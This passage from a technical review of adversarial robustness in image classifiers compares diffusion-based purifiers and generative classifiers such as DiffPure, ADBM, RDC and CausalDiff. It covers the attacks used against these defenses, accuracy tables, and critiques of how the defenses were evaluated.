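With about 512 test images, the later figures are nearly within each other's margins of error. Li and colleagues also tested a faster version of DiffPure with five denoising steps. They got 42.2% under ℓ∞ attacks and a mean of 49.1% when ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 12 and ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1 are included, the same figures as in the *DBLP* table above.

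By 2024 DiffPure had lost its lead on ℓ∞ attacks, though it was still far ahead of ℓ∞-trained networks on the other two. Nie and colleagues had reported that adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained classifier made it more robust, but in Lee and Kim's tests it lowered such a classifier's accuracy under attack from 69.03% to 58.24%.

### More than one try

DiffPure draws new noise on every run, so the same attacked image may fool the classifier on one run and not on the next. The tests above mostly classified each finished adversarial example once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that this understates the risk from an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly. They also argued that averaging gradients over many runs mixes useful directions with useless ones, because only some runs are easy to attack. Their attack concentrates on those runs.

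Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, checked the earlier attack programs and found errors in all of them. Because of rounding, one program evaluated the diffusion model at slightly different noise levels on the forward and backward passes. Programs for attacking guided purifiers ignored the part of the gradient that runs through the guidance. With these errors corrected, an ordinary attack of only ten steps reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% when each image was purified once. They then tested 256 images ten times each, using the larger classifier.

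| CIFAR-10 test | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | GDMP, clean | GDMP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attack, all ten answers must be right | 89.06% | 17.19% | 91.80% | 7.03% |
| ℓ∞ attack, majority vote of ten | 91.02% | 39.45% | 92.19% | 16.8% |
| Low-frequency attack, majority vote of 128 | 92.19% | 3.13% | 92.19% | 0.39% |

The first row is a strict test because all ten purifications must succeed. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, all ten would succeed only 35% of the time. This standard suits a spam filter, where the sender can try again, but is too strict for a system that sees each image once. The majority vote is the fairer measure of how well purification can work, since a defender could deploy it.

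With corrected gradients, the specialized attacks had little advantage over the plain one. Kassis and colleagues explain this with a theorem about the gradient. The diffusion model is itself a neural network, and an attack that follows the gradient through it can find inputs that make it produce the wrong natural-looking image. This undermines the argument that purification is safe because its output always looks natural.

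A faulty gradient inflated the reported accuracy of MimicDiffusion, a later purifier. MimicDiffusion generates each purified image from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance. The original test left out the gradient through the guidance, the only route from the input to the output, and reported 92.67% accuracy. With that gradient restored, accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote.

The low-frequency attack in the last row uses a different threat model, limiting the overall change by LPIPS, the perceptual distance, instead of ℓ∞. DiffPure's noise covers up sharp changes to single pixels, so the attack learns a separate smoothing filter for every pixel and makes smooth changes that spread over neighboring pixels. On ImageNet, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 0% with all three classifiers tested. *TARO* (2026) reports the same result for two CIFAR-10 purifiers, a newer version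 of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser, and introduces a purifier that it describes as substantially more robust to this attack.

This matters for a universal defense, which shouldn't depend on the attacker choosing pixel-level noise. An adversarially trained network kept only 0.78% accuracy under the same attack, so the result doesn't favor adversarial training. Kassis and colleagues took their LPIPS limit of 0.05 from earlier work on image changes that people don't notice.

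### Why purifiers help at all

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked images further from the originals, contrary to the usual explanation that it moves them back. On CIFAR-10, images attacked with PGD were an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the originals before purification and 3.64 after. The largest change to any one value grew from 0.031 to 0.316. Structural similarity, a measure closer to what people perceive, also got worse.

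Most of this movement comes from the purifier's own randomness, not the attack. When Yuezhang and Wei purified one image repeatedly with different noise, the results moved in quite different directions, with a mean correlation of 0.22. When they kept the noise fixed and varied the image slightly, the correlation was 0.93. The randomness affected the output about 170 times as much as attack-sized changes to the image.

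They then let the attacker know the noise that the purifier would use.

| Purifier | Random noise | Noise known to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 | 71.9% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, BPDA at 4/255 | 63.7% | 29.5% |

On CIFAR-10, about two thirds of the apparent robustness existed only because the attacker didn't know the noise. Averaging gradients over random runs made up for only part of that missing knowledge and left accuracy at 59.3%. The averaged attack targets the purifier's typical behavior, but the test uses a single run, and perturbations that work against different runs have almost nothing in common. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with the same kind of test, in which accuracy fell to 16.8%, according to Yuezhang and Wei.

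Yuezhang and Wei are probably too harsh in calling only the 23.7% genuine robustness and the rest gradient masking. A real attacker can't know noise that the defender hasn't drawn yet, and can never do better without that knowledge than with it. If PGD with known noise comes close to the best possible attack, the true accuracy of a single purification lies between roughly 24% and the 45% or so to which the best attacks on random noise have reduced it. An attacker who can resubmit images pushes the accuracy toward the lower end.

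The robustness that remains when the noise is known comes from compression. With fixed noise, a purifier maps slightly different images to nearly the same output, which shrinks the attack's effect before the image reaches the classifier. The compression rate is the distance between two outputs divided by the distance between their inputs.

| Noise level (of 1,000 steps) | Compression rate | Accuracy with known noise |
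|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.420 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

The same curve fitted two other ways of running the diffusion model, which suggests that compression is the deciding factor. A rough check against another experiment gives a similar result. At a rate of 0.231, an attack of 8/255 shrinks to about 1.8/255. In Hou and Liu's table, the ordinarily trained network kept 57.86% accuracy at 1/255 and 8.94% at 2/255, and 23.7% falls between the two.

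The diffusion model shrinks changes that make an image look unnatural but largely keeps those that lead to another natural image. This may partly explain why smooth, low-frequency changes survive purification so easily.

### Attacks computed on a different purifier

Purification works very well against attackers who don't know about the purifier. Li and colleagues tested four such attacks on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Three attacks only queried the defended system, and the fourth transferred adversarial examples from the unprotected classifier. DiffPure's accuracy averaged 92.20% under these attacks, compared with 93.93% on clean images. The best adversarially trained network averaged 81.38% under the same attacks.

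Attacks can succeed even when the defender keeps the purifier secret. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed a simple attack, PGD with averaged gradients, through one publicly available diffusion purifier. They created the attack images without access to the other purifiers they tested, which included an averaging filter, JPEG compression and several diffusion models. At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, counting only images that all the systems had classified correctly before the attack.

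The purifiers shared a classifier, which made it easier for attacks to transfer between them. This can't fully explain the transfer, though, because attacks computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones. Switching at random between several purifiers may therefore add little protection.

### Purifying features and patches

CLIPure (2025) builds on CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that the embeddings of an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a cat". Before this comparison, CLIPure adjusts the image's embedding, rather than its pixels, to make it more typical of natural images. One variant measures how typical the embedding is with a diffusion model trained on CLIP embeddings. The other uses the cosine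 of the angle between the image's embedding and that of the unfinished caption "a photo of a". Neither trains on attacks, and the second needs little enough computation that an attacker can compute gradients through the whole defense. The paper reports that, with AutoAttack run this way, accuracy was 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet.

The CIFAR-10 figure is about 16 points above the best adversarially trained network and about what people scored on attacked images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study. There is also a geometric reason for caution about the second variant. Let u be the image's embedding, t₀ that of the unfinished caption and t_k that of the caption for class k. Raising the cosine with t₀ moves u only within the plane that contains u and t₀, so the purified embedding is a·u + b·t₀ for some numbers a and b. The score for class k becomes

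t_k · (a·u + b·t₀) = a · (t_k · u) + b · (t_k · t₀)

As long as a is positive, purification can change the ranking only by adding a bonus to each class's score that depends on the class's caption. It's hard to see how such a bonus could turn a fragile classifier into one with 91% robust accuracy. Perturbations that fool CLIP by a wide margin should mostly still fool it after purification, so an independent attack would be a valuable test.

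Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, use a masked autoencoder. This network cuts an image into patches, hides some of them and rebuilds them from the rest. Its attention weights record how much each visible patch contributes to a hidden one. In a clean picture, the network relies on similar patches. After an attack that people can barely see, the weights shift to distant, unrelated patches and the rebuilt image gets much worse. Dou and colleagues prove a lower bound of the form

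L_adv ≥ ½ · L_clean + ½ · average of [ c₁ · ‖A_adv − A‖² − c₂ ]

where L is the reconstruction error, A the attention weights, and c₁ and c₂ stand for quantities that depend on the network. A large shift in attention therefore forces a large error. The purifier can't measure the shift directly, because it doesn't have the clean image, but a low reconstruction error implies that the shift is limited. AMRM-Pure adjusts the incoming image to keep the relations between patches intact and then passes it to the classifier.

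One version uses a standard masked autoencoder and the other a diffusion model built on the same principle. Neither needs adversarial examples, so the basic method trains only on clean images. Dou and colleagues report the best results to date on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet, but some come from versions they fine-tuned with a classification loss on ℓ∞ attacks. For those versions, only ℓ1, ℓ2 and other kinds of perturbation count as unseen. The sensitivity they describe is also specific to particular attacks. An attacker who knows the defense can search for a perturbation that fools the classifier but barely changes the attention weights, much as Tramèr and colleagues got past a detector by imitating clean class scores.

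### Purifiers tuned on attacks

DiffPure's diffusion model has never seen an attacked image. Several later purifiers have, and this generally helps. The adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM) starts from DiffPure's pretrained model and fine-tunes it on attacked images. If εₐ is the perturbation and x_tᵃ the attacked image after noise of level t, the model learns to follow the path

x_t = x_tᵃ − k_t · εₐ, with k = 0 at the highest noise level and k = 1 at t = 0

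ADBM starts denoising with the whole perturbation present and is designed to remove it gradually along with the noise, until none is left. DiffPure's model instead treats any perturbation that survives the noise as part of the image. Li and colleagues prove that ADBM would remove the perturbation perfectly if its training loss reached zero, but the loss can't reach zero in practice because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one.

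The training perturbations came from three PGD steps against the classifier behind the purifier, under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All the purifiers in the comparison were tested against full-gradient PGD with 20 random runs per step.

| Purifier, CIFAR-10 | Tuned on attacks | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Mean of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based purifier from 2021 | No | 87.93% | 37.65% | 36.87% | 57.81% | 44.11% |
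| Guided diffusion (GDMP) | No | 93.16% | 22.07% | 28.71% | 35.74% | 28.84% |
| DiffPure with extra random correction steps | No | 92.18% | 43.75% | 39.84% | 55.47% | 46.35% |
| DiffPure | No | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% | 49.1% |
| ADBM | ℓ∞ | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 53.5% |

ADBM gained 5.5 points on the ℓ∞ attack used in its training and almost as much on ℓ1, which was not used. Adversarial training of a classifier transfers much worse, with ℓ∞-trained networks scoring between 8% and 12% on ℓ1 in the same comparison. ADBM still relies mostly on Gaussian noise and natural-looking output, which probably explains why tuning it on one attack doesn't weaken it against others. The details of the training attack still matter, since mean accuracy was only 50.1% when the perturbations were generated without using the classifier.

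DBLP, the fast purifier in the comparison tables above, was also trained on ℓ∞ perturbations. Its reported accuracy is far above DiffPure's on ℓ1 attacks but no higher on ℓ2. AToP fine-tunes purifiers so that the classifier labels purified adversarial examples correctly. Li and colleagues report that AToP's designers found it ineffective for diffusion models. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reshapes perturbations to look more like Gaussian noise, then adds them to the diffusion model's training.

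Tuning on attacks seems to add about four points on average for ADBM, and perhaps more for DBLP. Neither gain is large compared with the accuracy purifiers have lost under corrected attacks, and both come from tests with one purification per image. The tuned purifiers would need to go through the majority-vote and low-frequency tests to show that their lead is real. Even if it is, their ℓ∞ results would be well below the 75% of the best adversarially trained networks.

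### The cost of purifying an image

Nie and colleagues timed DiffPure on one NVIDIA V100 GPU. The classifier alone took 0.055 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. With purification, it took 10.56 seconds at t* = 0.1, about 190 times as long, and 15.36 seconds at t* = 0.15. An ImageNet image took 17.14 seconds at the t* used in the tests. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) notes that purification time grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps.

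Most of those steps are unnecessary. Li and colleagues ran DiffPure with DDIM, a denoising method that adds no fresh noise and can take very large steps. Clean accuracy was 93.50% with 100 steps and 91.80% with one, while accuracy under ℓ∞ attack was 41.21% with 100 steps and 41.41% with one. DiffPure's original procedure can't be shortened this way, because its clean accuracy drops to 17.58% with one step. At roughly a tenth of a second per step on Nie and colleagues' hardware, a one-step purifier would take about three times as long as the classifier alone. A majority vote multiplies the purification time, by 10 or 128 in Kassis and colleagues' tests, unless the defender has enough hardware to run the copies in parallel.

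## Classifying with a generative model

A generative classifier models what the images of each class look like and picks the class under which the incoming image is most probable. Training it takes clean labelled images and no attacks. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) turned to this approach in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* after attacking DiffPure. They found that enough of the perturbation survived purification to fool the ordinary classifier behind the purifier, even though the purified images had not turned into another class. They therefore dropped that classifier and used the model of natural images to classify the images directly.

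### Bayes' rule with two classes

An ordinary classifier, also called discriminative, directly learns p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the image given the label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / Σₖ p(x|k) · p(k)

Here p(y) is the share of images that belong to class y. It cancels out if all classes are equally common.

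Suppose two independent numbers describe each picture, one for shape and one for texture. Among cats, shape follows a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and texture follows one with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. Among dogs, the means are −1 and −0.1, with the same standard deviations. Classifying by either number alone is correct about 84% of the time.

An average cat has shape 1 and texture 0.1. Each of these values is 7.39 times as probable for a cat as for a dog, so the picture as a whole is 54.6 times as probable under "cat". The probability that it shows a cat is therefore 54.6/55.6 ≈ 98%. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.2 can lower the shape to 0.8, which hardly matters, but can also lower the texture to −0.1, the average for a dog.

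| Picture | Ratio from shape | Ratio from texture | Product | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cat | 7.39 | 7.39 | 54.6 | 98% |
| Attacked cat | 4.95 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Average cat, compared under noise | 4.95 | 1.08 | 5.35 | 84% |
| Attacked cat, compared under noise | 3.60 | 0.93 | 3.33 | 77% |

The attack fools this generative classifier even though the classifier models the data perfectly. A perfect discriminative classifier would fail in the same way, because both compute the same p(y|x). Modelling the whole image can help only if learning is imperfect, or if the classifier departs from the exact probabilities in a useful way.

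The last two rows show one such departure, comparing the classes after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both shape and texture. They leave out the noise's own effect, which cancels on average. The noise increases the spread of shape only from 1 to 1.12, but that of texture from 0.1 to 0.51. Texture then has almost no effect on the result, and the attacked cat is still classified as a cat. Diffusion models work on noisy images, so a classifier built from one may get some robustness this way.

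### Learning more than the easiest clue

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains how imperfect learning can favor generative models. Suppose a network is trained to classify animals, and the background matches the label in nearly all training images. A discriminative network can classify those images confidently from the background alone. Their loss then flattens out, which leaves the network little signal to learn about the animal, and it memorizes the exceptions. A generative network has to model the whole image, so after learning the background, it can't lower its loss much further without learning the animal too.

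A generative model could also help with the clustered data studied by Frei and colleagues. Ordinary training on this data finds a fragile network, while an accurate model of each cluster would lead to the much more robust rule of picking the nearest center.

Li, Kumar and Pathak tested the idea on five collections of images or text in which the test data differ from the training data. In one, classifiers had to recognize tumors in slides from a hospital that supplied no training images. A diffusion-based generative classifier scored 90.8%, and an ordinary network 78.3%. In another, they had to tell whether a person is blond after training on photographs that included very few blond men. On each classifier's worst group, the generative one scored 69.4% and the ordinary one 50.5%, though balancing the classes brought a discriminative network to 68.9%.

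None of these tests involved an attacker. Li, Kumar and Pathak cite evidence that resistance to attacks doesn't carry over to such shifts in the data, and resistance to shifts may not carry over to attacks either. They also found that generative classifiers tend to favor features that vary little within a class. In the cat-and-dog example, that feature is the texture, the one the attacker can reverse.

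### Early results on digits, airplanes and frogs

In 2018 two teams independently reported that generative classifiers resisted attacks on MNIST's handwritten digits. Lukas Schott and colleagues modelled each digit class separately and searched for the version of each digit that best explained the image. The other team, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, wrote in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) that this search took thousands of random samples and tens of optimization steps for every image and class.

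Li, Bradshaw and Sharma used variational autoencoders, which summarize an image in a short random code and rebuild the image from it. Ten random codes per class were enough to estimate the image's log-probability under each class. The classifiers scored over 98% on clean digits. When a strong ℓ2 attack succeeded, the altered digits often looked ambiguous to people too, as they should if a classifier is robust.

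Natural images were harder. Two of the designs scored below 50% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the team tested robustness only on airplanes and frogs. Their most robust design kept 65.63% accuracy under PGD with budgets up to 0.1 (about 26/255). Adding momentum to PGD cut this to 37.60%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. On digits, adding momentum reduced accuracy from 30.78% to 4.97%. The model could also reject images that were improbable under every class, but on airplanes and frogs this missed attacks that people could see.

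Transfer attacks and attacks that used only the classifier's outputs were less successful than white-box attacks, so the team considered gradient masking unlikely. Tramèr and colleagues found two reasons to doubt this. Accuracy on digits stayed above zero even at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform gray. Trying a few thousand random changes also brought accuracy below 50%. The scores varied so much between runs that the classifier mislabelled even unaltered digits 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until the classifier got it wrong. This classifier was one of the 13 defenses that lost much of their reported accuracy to adaptive attacks.

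Later generative classifiers classified clean images accurately but had little or no robustness to attacks. Chen and colleagues tested one that computes p(x|y) using a model related to the diffusion model. It scored 95.04% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and StAdv attacks. Another, an energy-based model, scored 92.90% on clean images and 8.20% under ℓ∞ attacks.

### A generative classifier on top of ordinary features

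A hybrid avoids low clean accuracy by modelling the features of an ordinary network instead of the pixels. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma built one on VGG16, an older image classifier, and reached about 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhao, Pisu and colleagues extended this approach in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (December 2024). Their variational autoencoder models both the image and its VGG features, using three causes: the label y, a possible perturbation m, and everything else, z.

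They trained only on clean images, with m fixed at 0. At test time, a network estimates m from the image. The simplified training loss doesn't include that network, so it apparently isn't trained, and its estimates may be random noise.

The hybrid scored 92.48% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 70.11% on CIFAR-100. Under 30-step PGD on CIFAR-10, its accuracy stayed above 80% at a budget of 0.05 and was about 50% at 0.1. Zhao and colleagues say this attack uses the ℓ2 distance, so these budgets are hard to compare with the usual ones.

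Under FGSM, accuracy fell by less than ten points at budgets up to 0.2. A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker change every pixel value by as many as 51 brightness steps. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks lose far more accuracy at 8 brightness steps, so FGSM most likely missed existing adversarial examples. Zhao and colleagues used neither AutoAttack nor averaged gradients, and their randomized classifier is very similar to the one that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, so these figures are poor evidence of robustness.

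### Turning a diffusion model into a classifier

Chen and colleagues used a diffusion model that receives a class label. Its denoising error under each label stands in for the image's log-probability:

log p(x|y) ≈ C − E[ w_t · ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖² ]

Here ε is the noise added to the image, ε_θ is the network's prediction of it, and E averages over noise levels and random noise. C is a constant that they ignore. If a noisy picture shows a cat, the network should predict the noise more accurately when given the label "cat" than when given "dog". For example, if the average weighted error is 40 with "cat" and 43 with "dog", the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 95%.

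The right-hand side is only a lower bound on the log-probability, and it requires particular weights w_t. Researchers usually set all the weights to 1, which gives heavy noise more weight than the exact formula would. In the cat-and-dog example, this would make fine texture matter less. That may partly explain why the diffusion classifier resists attacks better than classifiers that compute p(x|y) more exactly.

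The complete defense, called the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), first adjusts the image:

1. Pick one noise level at random, add noise to the image, and compute the denoising error without a class label.
2. Change the image slightly to lower this error, keeping every value within 8/255 of the incoming image. Do this five times in total.
3. Add noise to the adjusted image at each of the T noise levels, and have the network predict the noise under every class label.
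4. Average the squared errors for each class and choose the class with the lowest average.

The first two steps, which Chen and colleagues call likelihood maximization, are a form of purification. The last two are the diffusion classifier proper.

With 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, the classifier needs 10,000 network calls per image. Using fewer noise levels hardly affects clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy considerably. Chen and colleagues instead changed the last layer to predict the noise for all classes at once, reducing the total to 1,005 calls, including likelihood maximization. This cut the time on one GPU from 9.86 to 1.43 seconds per image, compared with 0.60 for DiffPure and 0.01 for an ordinary network. Li and colleagues, who developed ADBM, say RDC needs several hundred times as many network calls as their purifier. However, RDC can run calls at different noise levels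 in parallel, while a purifier has to take its steps in order.

Other work tries to reduce this computation. *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses a network with 3.84% of DiffPure's parameters and reports accuracy 37.86 points above DiffPure's under PGD with EOT. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) replaces the diffusion model with one that generates images from coarse to fine. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a small ordinary classifier on a diffusion model's internal features and examines how robustness depends on the noise level and on which part of the network the features come from.

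### How well the diffusion classifier withstands attacks

Chen and colleagues tested on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2.

| Defense | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | Mean of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% | 68.81% |
| Likelihood maximization, ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% | 78.06% |
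| Both (RDC) | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% | 82.38% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ with synthetic images | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% | 47.85% |

The StAdv column raises the diffusion classifier's mean a great deal. This attack, which shifts pixels, reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 2.93% but did not fool the diffusion classifier on any image. The classifier may be insensitive to small shifts, or the attack may have failed to find shifts that would fool it.

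The figures for the diffusion classifier alone are the best supported. AutoAttack can follow its gradients directly, and they hardly vary between runs, with an average cosine similarity of about 98%. As a control, Chen and colleagues trained the network that predicts noise for all classes with an ordinary classification loss instead of the denoising loss. Its robust accuracy was 0% even though it still used random noise at test time, so randomness alone doesn't defeat the attacks. Learning to denoise seems to make the difference. The diffusion classifier's robust accuracy of 35.94% is better than the 25.5% of the ResNet trained with Gaussian noise, but only about half of what adversarial training achieves.

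The jump to 75.67% depends on likelihood maximization, which is much harder to attack. Its exact gradient requires second derivatives of the diffusion model, and Chen and colleagues had enough memory to compute it for one adjustment step but not for five. For the full five-step defense they used BPDA, which treats the adjustment as if it left the image unchanged. With one step, accuracy was 69.53% under attack with the exact gradient and 69.92% with BPDA, so they concluded that BPDA was sufficient. But BPDA's assumption is much closer to true for one small adjustment than for five. BPDA has also been badly misleading for other purifiers, such as GDMP.

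Likelihood maximization also depends heavily on randomness. With an ordinary classifier, accuracy under attack was 71.68% when each step drew one noise level at random, but 2.34% when each step averaged over all the noise levels. Chen and colleagues believe that the random steps smooth out the small regions where adversarial examples lie, and say that they accounted for randomness by averaging gradients. For RDC itself, accuracy was 68.75% whether they averaged over one, five or ten runs, but they checked this on only 64 images, again with BPDA.

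Combining the averaged version with the slower form of the diffusion classifier left 73.24% accuracy, so randomness can't explain everything. But the two parts alone left only 2.34% and 35.94%, and an attack that ignores the adjustment could easily make the combination look more robust than it is.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, for a finite set of images, the best possible diffusion model yields a classifier that compares the input with the stored examples of each class and favors the class with the closest ones. This ideal classifier scored 100% under AutoAttack. However, the stored examples included the test images with their labels, so each attacked image was closest to its own original. The result is therefore weak evidence of robustness on images that the model has never seen.

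RDC trains only on clean images, but its developers chose the 8/255 limit on adjustments by testing several limits under ℓ∞ attacks on 100 test images. The ℓ∞ attack is therefore not unseen. Results on other datasets are encouraging but imprecise because the samples are small. RDC kept 53.12% accuracy on 128 CIFAR-100 images and, at 4/255, 58.40% on 256 images from nine broad ImageNet classes. The best adversarially trained network in the ImageNet test kept 56.64%, a difference well within the margin of error. A follow-up by members of the same team provides robustness certificates for diffusion classifiers.

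### CausalDiff: separating what determines the label

RDC treats all the details of an image alike, while CausalDiff, by Zhang and colleagues, tries to separate them into two lists of numbers. S contains the factors that determine the label, such as the shape of a horse's head, and Z contains everything else needed to draw the picture, such as the background and coat color. A perturbation should end up in Z, which the classifier does not use.

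An encoder produces s and z for a training image, and a diffusion model uses them to denoise it. Inside the diffusion model, s adds a shift to the features and z multiplies them. The training loss has four terms:

L = α · E‖ε_θ(x_t, t, s, z) − ε‖² + γ · CE(s, y) + η · I(S; Z) + λ · KL( p(s, z|x) ‖ q(s, z) )

- The first term (α = 1) is the denoising error. To lower it, s and z together must describe the image.
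- The second (γ = 0.01) is the ordinary classification loss of a network that receives only s. It pushes information about the label into s.
- The third (η = 0.00001) estimates the mutual information between S and Z, which measures how much one reveals about the other. A helper network predicts s from z, and the term measures how much better its prediction fits the same image's s than another image's.
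- The fourth (λ = 0.01) keeps s and z close to a simple bell-curve distribution q, which limits how much detail they can store.

Zhang and colleagues trained for 1,440 rounds with the first term alone and then for 560 rounds with all four, using only clean images. In a tenth of cases they left out s and z, so the same network also learned to denoise without them. Classifying an image takes three stages:

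1. Purify the image in five steps, much as in RDC, but draw the random noise levels only from the lowest 50. Heavier noise would drown out the perturbation that this stage is meant to remove.
2. Start from the encoder's guess at s and z, and adjust both in ten steps so that the diffusion model denoises the purified image better. Each step uses ten noise levels.
3. Classify the resulting s.

### A toy dataset built to fit the theory

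Zhang and colleagues first tried the idea on 2,000 artificial samples. They drew eight random numbers for s and eight for z, mixed all sixteen with a random matrix to get x, and set the label according to a weighted sum of s. They then compared four small models under 100-step PGD. The table gives the average size of the smallest change that made each model fail.

| Model | ℓ∞ change | ℓ2 change | Accuracy at ℓ∞ budget 6.4 |
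|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 0.38 | 2.14 | 0% |
| Generative, using p(x\|y) | 0.24 | 1.12 | – |
| Causal, one combined factor | 5.30 | 9.58 | 61.4% |
| Causal, separate S and Z | 6.28 | 10.64 | 71.8% |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the discriminative model with the combined one, which raised the ℓ∞ figure from 0.38 to 5.30. Separating the factors raised it further, to 6.28. These data follow the theory exactly, so separation should help at least as much here as on photographs.

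Such large budgets can also change the correct label, because a large enough change to x amounts to a change in s. If the matrix entries come from a standard normal distribution, for example, a budget of about 5 is enough to change the correct label for most samples. A classifier that always recovered the true s would then score close to zero at 6.4, because the test still uses the original labels. An accuracy of 71.8% at that budget would suggest that PGD did not attack the model effectively.

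### CausalDiff on photographs

On CIFAR-10, CausalDiff reports a mean accuracy of 86.39%, the highest of any defense in its comparison. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks is 83.01%, nearly eight points above the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench. The table also includes results with parts of the defense removed.

| Version | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv | Mean of the three attacks |
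|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CausalDiff | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% | 86.39% |
| Without purification | 91.21% | 69.14% | 84.96% | 91.21% | 81.77% |
| Purification, ordinary classifier | 83.20% | 74.61% | 75.59% | 82.23% | 77.48% |
| Encoder's s, no purification or search | 91.99% | 0.00% | 0.00% | – | – |

The test used 512 images. For ℓ∞ and ℓ2, Zhang and colleagues ran the four attacks in standard AutoAttack and passed gradients through all three stages of the defense. StAdv, run for 100 steps, fooled the full defense on only two images, and it was similarly ineffective against RDC. A separate test with BPDA and 20 random runs per gradient left accuracy at 88.48%, so BPDA was weaker here than the full gradient.

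CausalDiff kept 56.25% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy was only 65.62%. On German traffic signs, it scored 97.85% on clean images and 80.86% under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

Some knowledge of attacks also went into the design. Zhang and colleagues justify the low noise levels by showing that these best separate clean images from attacked ones, and they used the value of η that did best under ℓ∞ AutoAttack. CausalDiff meets the definitions used for clean-only training, but the ℓ∞ attack probably doesn't count as unseen.

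### Does separating the factors cause the robustness?

The most direct evidence comes from training without the term that keeps S and Z apart (η = 0). Without purification, this version scored 65.04% under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 69.14% at the chosen value of η. A four-point difference on 512 images could be chance, and a second training run might change it. Even if the difference is real, the model keeps most of its accuracy without the term. Setting η = 0 doesn't remove the separation entirely, because the classification loss still gives S and Z different roles, but the result gives little reason to think that separation accounts for most of the robustness.

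The encoder's result is harder to reconcile with the causal explanation. The encoder learned the same S under the same loss, and the same small network classifies its output, yet accuracy under attack is zero. Robustness appears only when the defense searches for s at test time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the encoder is imprecise around attacked images, and that the search corrects this because the final s has to help the diffusion model account for the whole image.

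That is possible, but the search starts from the encoder's guess and takes only ten steps with a learning rate of 0.00001. Unless the gradients are very large, s ends up close to where it began, so an image that fools the encoder by a wide margin should usually fool the full system too. The search could instead protect the classifier by making gradients hard to follow, since an attack has to differentiate through ten rounds of optimization, each with fresh random noise.

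Attackers can check this with little compute by generating adversarial examples on the encoder and the small classifier alone, where AutoAttack always succeeds, and submitting them to the full defense. This approach worked against CrossMax, but Zhang and colleagues do not report testing it.

Purification accounts for much of the rest. Chen and colleagues' likelihood maximization, rebuilt on the same type of diffusion model, scored 53.32% with an ordinary classifier. CausalDiff's version, which uses lower noise levels, scored 74.61%. This 21-point gain doesn't involve S or Z, and it is about five times the gain from the term that separates the factors.

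Randomness may have inflated all of these figures, because no reported test combined full gradients with averaging over random runs, as the attacks that lowered DiffPure's accuracy did. The AutoAttack test used the full gradient but ran the standard suite, which doesn't average, and the test that did average used BPDA instead of the full gradient. Dou and colleagues cite several studies reporting that AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of other diffusion-based defenses.

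No independent attack on CausalDiff appears to have been published by early December 2026. One likely reason is the computing time required. Classifying an image takes about five seconds, so a 100-step attack with 20 runs per step would take at least 59 days for 512 images processed one at a time. A smaller experiment, not yet done on photographs, could still test the causal explanation. It would compare a model trained with separate factors to one trained with a single combined factor, with the same purifier and search for both, under attacks that use full, averaged gradients.

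## Guarantees against every attack within a set distance

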